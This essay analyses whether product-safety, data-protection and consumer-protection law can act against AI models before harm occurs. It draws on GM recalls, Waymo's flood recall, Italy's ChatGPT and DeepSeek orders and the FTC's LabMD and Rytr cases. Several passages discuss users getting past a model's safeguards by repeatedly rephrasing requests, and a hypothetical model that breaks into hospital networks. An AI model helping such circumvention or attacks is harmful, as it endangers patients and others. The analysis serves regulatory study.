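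GM blamed the owners, many of whom had mounted heavy campers on their trucks. It argued that a wheel is defective only if it fails within the weight limits in the owner's manual. The government argued that a large number of failures proves a defect whatever the cause, and the trial judge agreed. Judge Leventhal, writing for the appeals court, rejected both positions. He held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes any abuse by owners that the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from age and ordinary wear do not count.

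A "significant" number of failures need only be more than trivial, and it need not be a large percentage. Whether the number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often similar parts fail, and how important the part is to safety. A brake may therefore be defective when a door handle that fails equally often is not.

The court also divided the burden of proof. The government must prove a significant number of failures and rule out age and wear. It does not have to explain why the parts failed, because the court then presumes that owners used their trucks in foreseeable ways. The manufacturer can rebut this by proving gross abuse that it could not have foreseen. The court sent the case back for trial so that GM could try to do so, since one owner's loaded truck had weighed 9,700 pounds, when the limit for these trucks was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds depending on the tyres.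 But GM had fixed a plate to every truck that gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds, and its own lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

A judge in such a case hears the evidence afresh, and the government must show that a defect more likely than not exists. This scrutiny is much closer than the review for manifest error in *Pfizer*. The government can lose even with the presumption, as it did in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987), a trial court decision about a different GM car. The court restated the test and required that the defect had caused the vehicles' failures.

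Two years after the wheels case, GM argued that a defect was no longer worth a warning because most of the failures had already happened. In 1965 Chevrolets and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks, a metal plug in the carburettor could come loose and spill petrol onto the engine. GM's own figures showed 665 fires. It predicted at most three more injuries, since few of the cars were still on the road. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit assumed that this forecast was correct but still ruled against GM. Some cars would certainly catch fire, and the judges thought that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large for a part that GM admitted was defective.

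They also pointed out that the agency had dropped the matter in 1970 because GM predicted a sharp decline in failures, and that prediction was wrong. However, GM only had to write to the cars' owners. The 1975 decision had called for a common-sense balance of safety against cost, so a judge might weigh three injuries differently if the remedy cost much more than mailing letters.

### One flood and 3,791 cars

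A mechanical defect usually affects only some units, and an investigator has to count failures to find out how many, but a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the same version.

On April 20, 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove on. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) links the recall that followed to flooding in San Antonio, Texas.

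Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because one car had driven into floodwater. It described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form that manufacturers file when they recall a product, and estimated that 100% of the systems had the defect. It had not seen the other 3,790 cars drive into floods. It inferred that they would behave the same way because they ran the same generations of software, and that a car in deep water could go out of control.

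Waymo's remedy, which took less than a day, was to change its maps and weather rules to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. Its safety board decided on the recall four days later, when every car already had the change. The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report on May 6. No car went back to a workshop, and Waymo did not have to write to owners because it owned the whole fleet.

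Other Waymo recalls have rested on more evidence. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 systems because the cars could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Motor1 reported at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus. That December, Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company planned a voluntary recall. The flood recall was also voluntary, so no judge had to decide whether a single car's failure in a flood is a "significant number" of failures.

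### Where the method breaks down

A dangerous ability in a general-purpose AI model is like the Waymo fault in that every copy of the same version has it. If a laboratory shows that a model can break into a hospital network, nobody needs to test each copy. That establishes the hazard, but the risk is much harder to estimate than for a car or a socket cover.

A chatbot may not be a product under the European regulation, which covers any "item" likely to reach consumers and does not mention software sold on its own. Software does count when it controls another product, such as a toy. More specific EU laws also take precedence on the risks they cover, and the EU AI Act has its own powers to withdraw or recall a model. Even if the regulation applied in full, its method would be difficult to apply.

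An official is supposed to start with the intended user using the product as expected, such as someone hammering in a nail. Nobody can name such a use for a general-purpose model, or set the equivalent of a weight limit. The official can still write harm scenarios, but the guidelines acknowledge that with a little effort one could invent hundreds for almost any product. With a model there is no obvious place to stop, and because the rating comes from the worst scenario, it depends heavily on the official's imagination.

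The official must also guess how someone who wants to cause harm will behave. Unlike the child in the socket example, a criminal keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a model's safeguards block 85% of individual requests for help with an attack. Someone who asks once has a 15% chance of getting through, but someone who asks ten times in different words has about an 80% chance, if each attempt is independent. The official would have to estimate how persistent the model's worst users are without any accident statistics to rely on.

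There is also no failure rate like the one for GM's wheels. When a wheel breaks, the product has failed, but a model that helps a criminal has done what its user asked, and only its safeguards have failed. An official could count safeguard failures, but the count would depend on how many people tried to get past the safeguards and how skilled they were. If a laboratory's experts get past them in six attempts out of ten, that rate shows how experts perform but is a poor guide to how many members of the public will try.

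The grid also depends on the assumption that products fail one at a time. In the earlier example, a model with 20 million users led to an estimated 0.3 successful hospital attacks a year. That is a chance of about one in 67 million per user, which falls in the bottom row of the grid, so the risk is rated low even if patients could die. But if the official treats the model as a single product, the relevant probability is the one-in-four chance of at least one successful attack in a year, and the risk is rated serious for anything worse than a minor injury. The same facts can produce the lowest rating or the highest, and the method gives officials no basis for choosing between them.

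Finally, there may be nothing to send back. The European regulation defines a recall as a measure to get consumers to return a product. This hardly matters if a developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can change or switch off the model for everyone, as Waymo did with its cars. That would be more effective than an ordinary recall. In the 1970s, about 75% of owners responded to vehicle recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair, but only 7.6% did in one case where GM refused to pay. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download. No authority can collect those copies, and people likely to misuse them are especially unlikely to delete them.

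### Foreseeable misuse

Product lawyers have a good reply to part of this, because the law already accounts for misuse. The European definition of a safe product covers every reasonably foreseeable use, and under the guidelines officials should consider even uses that the instructions forbid, because warnings do not always work. The guidelines also cover bystanders, such as someone hit by a splinter from a neighbour's chainsaw. When the nature of a product requires it, officials must assess its protection against "malicious third parties" and any functions that learn or change over time.

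Similarly, under American vehicle law, GM could not escape responsibility by printing weight limits in a manual when it knew owners ignored them. An AI developer that forbids hacking in its terms of use is in much the same position, and the ban is evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse.

The reply works well against the objection that a model has no intended use, because the legal test is how people will actually use a product. It works less well for deliberate harm to others. The European provision on malicious third parties is about outsiders who tamper with a product, for instance by taking over a baby monitor, and does not obviously cover an owner who uses the product to harm someone else. Authorities do not recall kitchen knives because some buyers will foreseeably stab people. The EU passed a separate law on explosives precursors to keep certain chemicals away from people who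 might make bombs.

The presumptions of serious risk raise a similar difficulty. One of them applies when a product is linked to severe or fatal harm and its users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves. Patients in a hacked hospital cannot protect themselves, but they are not the model's users. The conditions for the harm must also be "inherently linked to the hazard of the product", and a developer would argue that a criminal's decision to attack the hospital does not meet that test.

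A regulator who still wanted to use product law could borrow the idea of a safety margin from the wheels case. GM had allowed for an overload of 15%, which experts for consumer groups thought too little, but the judges did not expect GM to foresee a truck loaded to 12,000 pounds. For an AI model, the equivalent question is how hard it should be to get around the safeguards. An amateur who spends an afternoon rephrasing requests is surely foreseeable. A team of experts working for three months may be closer to the 12,000-pound truck, but one success by such a team could do far more damage than a broken wheel.

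## Data protection: acting on unlawful processing

A data protection authority can often act without estimating how likely harm is, because it acts on breaches of rules about personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A product regulator does have to make that estimate, for example of how likely a socket cover is to kill a child. Under the GDPR, every EU country has an authority that can order a company to stop using personal data, and it does not have to prove that anyone has suffered harm or is likely to. In 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power to cut Italian users off from ChatGPT for about four weeks.

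### A breach instead of a forecast

The GDPR covers all "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose, usually the person's consent, a contract with that person, or a *legitimate interest* of the company that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. The company must also explain what it does with the data, keep it secure, and let people object or ask for corrections. A company that breaches any of these duties infringes the regulation even if nobody notices. Unlike a court hearing a compensation claim, a data protection authority considers damage only when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be.

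The company bears much of the burden of proof because it must be able to show that it complies. A developer that cannot show which legal basis it chose before training is therefore exposed to enforcement, even if a suitable one was available.

Some data protection rules still require forecasting. Security measures must be appropriate to the risk, and judging a legitimate interest requires weighing what the processing may do to people. But in these cases the authority is assessing the company's own use of data, which it can mostly learn about from the company's records, and it does not have to guess what a stranger will do with the product.

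### Checks before the processing starts

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks, and list the measures that will reduce them.

If the assessment indicates a high risk that the company has not reduced, Article 36 requires the company to consult the authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in a complex case. If it thinks the plan would break the rules, it can use any of its powers, including banning the processing before it begins and therefore before it can have a victim.

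The weakness is that companies assess themselves, so one that writes no assessment, or rates its own risk as low, will not consult anybody. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but the first draft of the impact assessment it later sent to Italy was dated February 24, 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined the company. The Garante did not charge OpenAI with breaching Article 35.

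### Orders, fines and emergencies

Article 58(2) lists the authority's corrective powers, and Article 66 adds an emergency procedure. The main measures are these:

| Measure | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|
| Warning | The planned processing is likely to break the rules |
| Reprimand | The processing has broken the rules |
| Order to comply | No express condition; the order can set a method and a deadline |
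| Temporary or permanent limit, including a ban | No express condition |
| Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent infringement |
| Emergency measure in one country, for up to three months | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights |

Even a warning, which concerns future conduct, requires the regulator to predict a breach of data protection law, not an injury. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a warning it issued to users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which can generate realistic images or audio of real people.

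When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead and the others cooperate with it, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act on its own territory. In an emergency, Article 66 lets a national authority bypass the lead and then ask the European Data Protection Board, in which all the authorities sit, for an urgent binding decision within two weeks.

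A company can challenge a binding decision in the courts of the authority's own country. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that those courts must review such decisions in full, which is much closer scrutiny than the manifest-error review in *Pfizer*. Fines are especially vulnerable to challenge. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the judges largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

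### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry. On March 30 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy until further notice.

The order did not depend on the people the bug had affected. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data, that it had no legal basis for training on the data, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. It also objected that OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but had nothing in place to keep out younger children, who might receive answers unsuitable for them. A temporary order needed less proof than a final one, and at this stage the Garante had found only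 that the processing *could* infringe the GDPR.

The legal newsletter IRIS Merlin reports that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante's president had signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the full panel of four approved it on April 8. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quotes on a mailing list, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the matter could not wait for the panel. His objection has some force, since ChatGPT had already been online for four months. The Garante could have replied that a continuing breach affects more people every day, but that is true of almost any breach.

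On April 11 the panel offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to publish a notice about training for everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never opened ChatGPT, and to link to it where new users would see it before registering. OpenAI had to give people in Italy a way to object to training, and a way to correct false statements about themselves, or to have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible. It had to rely on consent or a legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training. It also had to ask users their age. Two further conditions had later deadlines: an age-verification system, due to start by September 30, and an information campaign in the Italian media.

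OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. It was still researching corrections and in the meantime offered people an email address and a form. The age check asked for a date of birth, which a child could make up. For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers, but the Garante protested that it had not agreed to any of this.

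The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, had not proved that it chose a legal basis before training, had published inadequate privacy notices, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

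### Why the court annulled the fine

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so in 2023 the Garante could act alone. On January 26, 2024, it opened formal proceedings. Twenty days later the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment and became the lead authority.

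The judge relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, under which a case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before the first authority has made its final decision. The Garante had not made one, so it should have sent the whole file to the Irish authority. It had sent only the part about continuing breaches and kept the part about breaches it regarded as finished. The judge found no legal basis for that division, and thought it would force a court to settle the merits before deciding which authority had jurisdiction. Other national authorities had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

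In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga dispute this. They argue that the judge explained why Italy had lost the case but never showed that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. They doubt that it can, because a lead authority's power comes from the establishment. If so, nobody can punish the violations of ChatGPT's first months. The data breach is an example of this problem. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), OpenAI had to report it within 72 hours of the event, and that deadline fell one day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish company.

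The judge's concern for a clear rule is reasonable, but the rule rewards a company that sets up in Europe just before an expected fine. The ruling comes from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 PPC Land noted that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. The Garante has temporarily taken the decision off its website.

The ruling restricts anticipatory enforcement less than it restricts punishment. The judge was deciding on the 2024 fine, not the 2023 block, and named Article 66 as one of the exceptions that still let a national authority act. In an emergency, an authority could therefore block a service for up to three months even if another country's authority led the case.

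### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), a press release issued that day, cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and did not fall under the GDPR.

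On January 30 the Garante found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) declared the processing unlawful and banned it with immediate effect. The companies had not answered the Garante's main questions. Their privacy policy was in English only and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and they had not appointed a representative in the EU.

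The Garante acted two days after the first letter. It could move so quickly because nearly all its evidence came from the companies' reply and their published policy. It did not have to show that anyone in China had misused an Italian's data, or how likely that was. The order imposes a "definitive" ban but reserves further decisions until the investigation ends.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a softer approach to the same app. In February 2025 DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent user data abroad without proper consent, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April after the company made changes. Italy's ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data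 Forum. The two regulators had similar concerns, and the main difference was that DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's, much as OpenAI had cooperated with the Garante in 2023.

Christakis and Monga point out that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. If DeepSeek set up in one EU country a month before any of them issued a fine, the Rome ruling would stop them all. The Italian ban would be safer than a pending fine because the Garante has already imposed it, although DeepSeek could argue that an order issued during an unfinished investigation is not final.

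### Two attempts to stop AI training

Authorities have also tried to stop companies from using personal data to train AI models. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. Because X agreed to stop, no judge decided whether the training was lawful.

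The DPC had handled Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, without going to court. In June 2024 it persuaded the company to postpone training models on adults' public posts. Over nearly a year Meta made its notices clearer and its objection forms easier to use, removed identifying details from the data, and added filters to the model's output. It announced that training would start in late May 2025.

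A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta before training began. The association had to show a likely breach but did not need an injured client. On May 23, 2025, the court refused. After the provisional examination that urgent proceedings allow, it concluded that Meta had a legitimate interest in training, and that this interest prevailed because Meta had sufficiently reduced the effect on users. Users could object or make their posts private. The judges also noted that the DPC had not acted to stop the plan.

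The changes Meta made over a year helped it in court, because safeguards are part of the test of whether a breach exists when the legal basis is a legitimate interest. The DPC's informal pressure probably did more for users than a refused injunction could, though it also made the court more likely to refuse one.

### What this route cannot reach

Suppose the developer of the model that took over a simulated hospital network had fully complied with the GDPR. It had a legal basis for its training data, published clear notices, respected objections and checked ages. The model could still break into the hospital, because it would have learned how mostly from code, manuals and accounts of past attacks. Removing every name from that material would leave the ability intact. A data protection authority would have no grounds to act, however convincing the test.

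A real attack would expose patient records, which is a data breach. But the hospital has the duty to secure those records, the attacker is the one who processes them unlawfully, and the developer never held them. The developer does process the attacker's account details and requests, and an ambitious authority might argue that its impact assessment should cover what attackers do with the model's answers. However, Article 35 is about risks from processing personal data, and the danger to patients comes from the model's hacking ability. That danger would be just as great if the attacker had used the model anonymously.

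Even when an authority finds a breach, the remedy may not reduce the anticipated harm. None of the Garante's nine conditions limited what ChatGPT could do for an adult. The Garante's orders also covered only the data of people in Italy. That scope suits the aim of protecting their data, but someone in another country could still use a blocked model to attack an Italian hospital. An order about DeepSeek's own service does not cover the models DeepSeek publishes for download.

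The most drastic remedy would be to delete a model. In its Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested during the talks with Meta, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority might order this if a company had trained the model unlawfully and lesser steps would not be enough. Deletion would remove a dangerous ability only incidentally, since an equally dangerous model with lawful training data would stay on the market.

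### A substitute for AI safety powers?

Almost every AI service handles personal data, so a data protection authority can find a reason to examine almost any of them. One objection is that these authorities could accidentally become general AI regulators, able to remove a whole service over a defective privacy notice without having to consider how dangerous the service is or what its users would lose. The ChatGPT order gives this objection some support, because the Garante's concern about unsuitable answers for children was closer to product safety than to privacy, and the order also cut off adults.

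The reply in the regulators' favour is that they are enforcing a law that already applies. Il Foglio (2023) argued soon after the ChatGPT order that Europe did not have to wait for a special AI law, because its data protection rules already regulated AI. The DeepSeek order fits that defence well, because the Garante tied each finding to an article of the GDPR and no finding concerned what the model could do.

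That is a good answer to the charge of overreach, but it also limits the power to cases involving personal data. Even within that limit, results have been uneven. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the authorities with real changes at OpenAI, Meta and X, but the only fine in Europe over the launch of a generative AI service has been overturned. According to PPC Land, courts have annulled or companies are contesting nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. Authorities seeking to change a company's conduct quickly have done better with a temporary order and a list of conditions than with a fine.

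Governments would also be relying on rules that they may relax for other reasons. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals that PPC Land covered in mid-2026, would give companies new grounds for training AI on personal data and narrow the definition of personal data. Some processing that is now a breach would become lawful, so an authority that had used those breaches to restrain a dangerous model would lose its legal basis for doing so, even though the model would be no safer.

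## Consumer protection: injury that is likely but has not happened

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most kinds of business, whether or not they involve personal data. A practice that has not yet hurt anyone can still be unfair if it is likely to, so the Commission, like a product regulator, has to forecast injury. Two of its cases, one about a cancer laboratory's patient files and one about an AI writing tool, raised the questions of how likely the injury must be and whether a company is responsible for what its customers might do.

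### The unfairness test

Congress originally left the word "unfair" undefined. In 1978 the Commission tried to use it to ban all advertising aimed at children, and Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut for several days. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, recounts this history. In 1980 the commissioners wrote to two senators to explain the limits they would observe, and in 1994 Congress put the core of that letter into section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018). The Commission may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

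1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The section is headed "Standard of proof", but it sets out what the Commission must prove without specifying how convincing the evidence must be.

In the 1980 letter, the FTC explained that substantial injury usually means lost money, but that unwarranted risks to health and safety count too. In 1973, for instance, the Commission settled a case against a company that had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Emotional upset does not ordinarily count, and neither do "trivial or merely speculative harms". But a footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does a little harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm".

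The Commission normally trusts buyers to avoid injury through their own choices, and it intervenes when a seller obstructs those choices. In one case, a company's workers dismantled home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought its services. The Commission does not expect buyers to take impractical precautions, such as hiring experts to test everything they buy. It also weighs a practice's harms against its benefits, including the burdens a remedy would impose, such as extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

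### LabMD's patient files

LabMD tested tissue samples for cancer and held data on more than 750,000 patients. In 2005 its billing manager violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music files, on her work computer. She shared a folder that came to include a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. For 11 months in 2007 and 2008, anyone on the network could download the file, and two to five million people were logged in at any moment.

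Tiversa, a data security company, is the only outsider known to have taken the file. It downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were downloading it too. LabMD refused, and Tiversa passed the file to the FTC, which charged in 2013 that LabMD's lax security was an unfair practice.

The FTC first tried the case before an administrative law judge, who hears evidence inside the agency. The judge dismissed it in 2015. No patient had reported an injury in the seven years since the exposure, and the judge held that the FTC had proved the "possibility" of harm but not its "probability", according to Mondaq's *FTC Case Against LabMD Dismissed Due to Lack of Harm*. A thief is unlikely to hold a stolen identity for seven years without using it. But victims seldom learn which file their identity was stolen from, so some injuries may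 not have been traced to the exposure.

In July 2016 the commissioners unanimously reversed the judge. They held that disclosing medical data is a substantial injury in itself. They also held that "likely" means a significant risk, so a practice can be unfair even when the chance of injury is low, if the injury would be large. This is close to the reading of "endanger" in *Ethyl*.

Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal, Finds Unfair Data Security Practices* explains that the Commission relied on two earlier cases. In *International Harvester*, it had found that an accident rate below 0.001% posed a serious risk. In *Wyndham*, where hackers had stolen customer data from a hotel group, the Third Circuit had considered the probability and size of the harm together. The court also said that conduct "can be unfair before actual injury occurs", according to JD Supra's *The LabMD Case*.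 But neither company was pursued only for future injury. The Wyndham hackers had already run up $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, and the accident rate in *International Harvester* implies that accidents had happened.

The FTC may not have needed its broad reading of "likely." When it announced the decision, it said its lawyers had proved that both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm were high.

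In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), a preliminary ruling, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the Commission's order while LabMD appealed. LabMD had closed by then and had less than $5,000 in cash. The judges did not believe that "likely" could reasonably cover something with a low likelihood, and they doubted that a privacy harm with no further consequences was enough. They quoted the passage on speculative harm from the Commission's 1980 letter but did not discuss the letter's footnote on significant risk.

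### What the 2018 ruling left open

LabMD won the final ruling, in June 2018, for a different reason. The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but struck down the order because it was too vague to enforce. The order required LabMD to run a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The judges described a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC accused LabMD of omitting some measure, and an expert for each side disagreed about whether a reasonable program needed it. A judge could not determine from the order which expert was right. A judge who required the measure anyway would be rewriting the order, and after a few such disputes would be managing the company. The penalty for a violation was then up to $41,484 a day, so LabMD needed to know in advance what the order forbade.

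The judges suggested that a narrower complaint, about LimeWire alone, might have supported an order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. An order telling an AI developer to maintain "reasonable safeguards" would face the same objection, but an order to block a described type of request from unverified users would be more likely to survive it.

The court did not decide whether "likely" means probable, or whether exposing medical data is an injury if nobody misuses the data. It also made unfairness harder to prove by requiring a basis in an established legal standard, such as negligence law. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the 1980 letter, which treats consumer injury as sufficient on its own.

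In 2016 the judges doubted the Commission's reading of "likely" even under *Chevron* deference, and since *Loper Bright* they would no longer have to defer to it.

The difference matters for the model that took over a simulated hospital network. By the earlier estimate, the chance of a successful attack within a year is about one in four. That is a significant risk of a grave injury, but the injury is not probable. The chance passes 50% after about two years and four months, so whether the model is "likely" to cause injury depends on how far ahead the Commission looks. Section 45(n) does not specify a period.

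### Rytr and the means to deceive

In September 2024, the FTC charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a feature for testimonials and reviews. The feature could turn a few words from a subscriber into a detailed, genuine-sounding review. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

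The FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of supplying the *means and instrumentalities* of deception. Under the second theory, a company that gives others the means to mislead the public itself violates Section 5. Rytr settled, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, objecting that the FTC had not alleged that anyone had published a single false review written with Rytr.

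Ferguson later became chairman, and on December 22, 2025, the Commission set the order aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, it named three situations in which courts and the Commission had accepted the theory, and found that Rytr fitted none of them:

| When a supplier is liable | Why the Commission thought Rytr was not |
|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Rytr wrote no such material; its customers might have |
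| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool could draft an honest review for a customer to edit |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break Section 5 | The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or that anyone had published the reviews |

The Commission also concluded that its unfairness charge failed, because it had not shown that injury was likely and had no evidence for its assertion that the tool had almost no legitimate use. It added that the ban burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review its old orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the reversal as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

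The Commission's strongest point is the lack of evidence that the generated reviews were published, though investigators could perhaps have found some by comparing text from Rytr's records with reviews posted online. Its answer on what Rytr knew is less persuasive. Rytr could see how many reviews its users generated, and somebody who generates ten thousand in a month has plainly not tried ten thousand products.

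No judge has considered either version of the case, because Rytr agreed to the ban and later to its removal. The law firm Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the removal as a retreat from cases built on speculative misuse by customers, but a later Commission could bring such cases again.

### Liability for what a tool can do

Ferguson objected that the theory against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people use all of them to write false advertisements. Almost every tool has illegal uses, and a supplier liable for all of them could sell very little. A ban also takes the tool away from honest users, and it achieves little if a fraudster can get the same fake review from any general chatbot, which is the problem of marginal risk.

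Those who favour liability can answer that Rytr, unlike a pencil, makes up the review. Inventing thousands of convincing customers used to take a lot of work, which limited the fraud, and Rytr sold a service that did this work. Readers cannot tell a fake review from a real one, so they cannot avoid the injury. Stopping one supplier is also far easier than finding thousands of anonymous reviewers. Product law already expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

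The case against a supplier depends largely on how it presents the tool and what it knows. Ferguson quoted the Supreme Court's 2005 *Grokster* decision on file-sharing software, but the Court ruled against the distributors because there was evidence that they had promoted the software for illegal copying. Rytr's separate feature for reviews looks harder to defend than a general writing assistant that will write a review if asked.

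The developer of a general-purpose model knows that some users will misuse it, but not which ones, unless it sees in its logs that, for example, one account is probing a hospital's computers. On the Commission's own list, the developer would be most exposed to enforcement for continuing to serve that account, and much less exposed for releasing the model. The theory also concerns deception, so it fits a model that writes emails that appear to come from a patient's bank better than one that breaks into the hospital's network.

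An unfairness claim fits the hospital better. The patients are not the developer's customers, but LabMD's patients were not its customers either, since it worked for their doctors. Patients also cannot protect themselves against an attack on the hospital. The last condition, that the benefits not outweigh the injury, is the difficult one, because the benefits of a model with 20 million users are bound to look larger than the harm from 0.3 attacks a year. The FTC could avoid that comparison by challenging a narrower practice, such as offering the model without a check on who is asking for help with attacks. It would then have to weigh the injury only against what users would lose if the developer added the check.

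### Chatbot makers in 2026

Despite its retreat in Rytr, the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It did not specify the conduct. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to both companies in October. The FTC does not need proof of likely injury to issue a subpoena, and it had not announced charges.

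State attorneys general have gone to court, including Florida's, who accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The first request covers new models, which cannot have hurt anybody yet, but the case for it starts from injuries that Florida says have already happened.

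Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in mid-October, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes accusations that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults. The complaint about hacking agents comes closest to anticipatory enforcement, but it accompanies claims of harm already done.

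Several of these cases also allege deception, which the FTC can challenge without meeting Section 45(n)'s three conditions because they apply only to unfairness. A developer that advertises a model as safe when its own tests show otherwise can be charged with deception whether or not an attack is likely. Arizona has taken this route under state law, and *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety. The remedy is weak, because a developer can correct the false claim and go on selling the same model.

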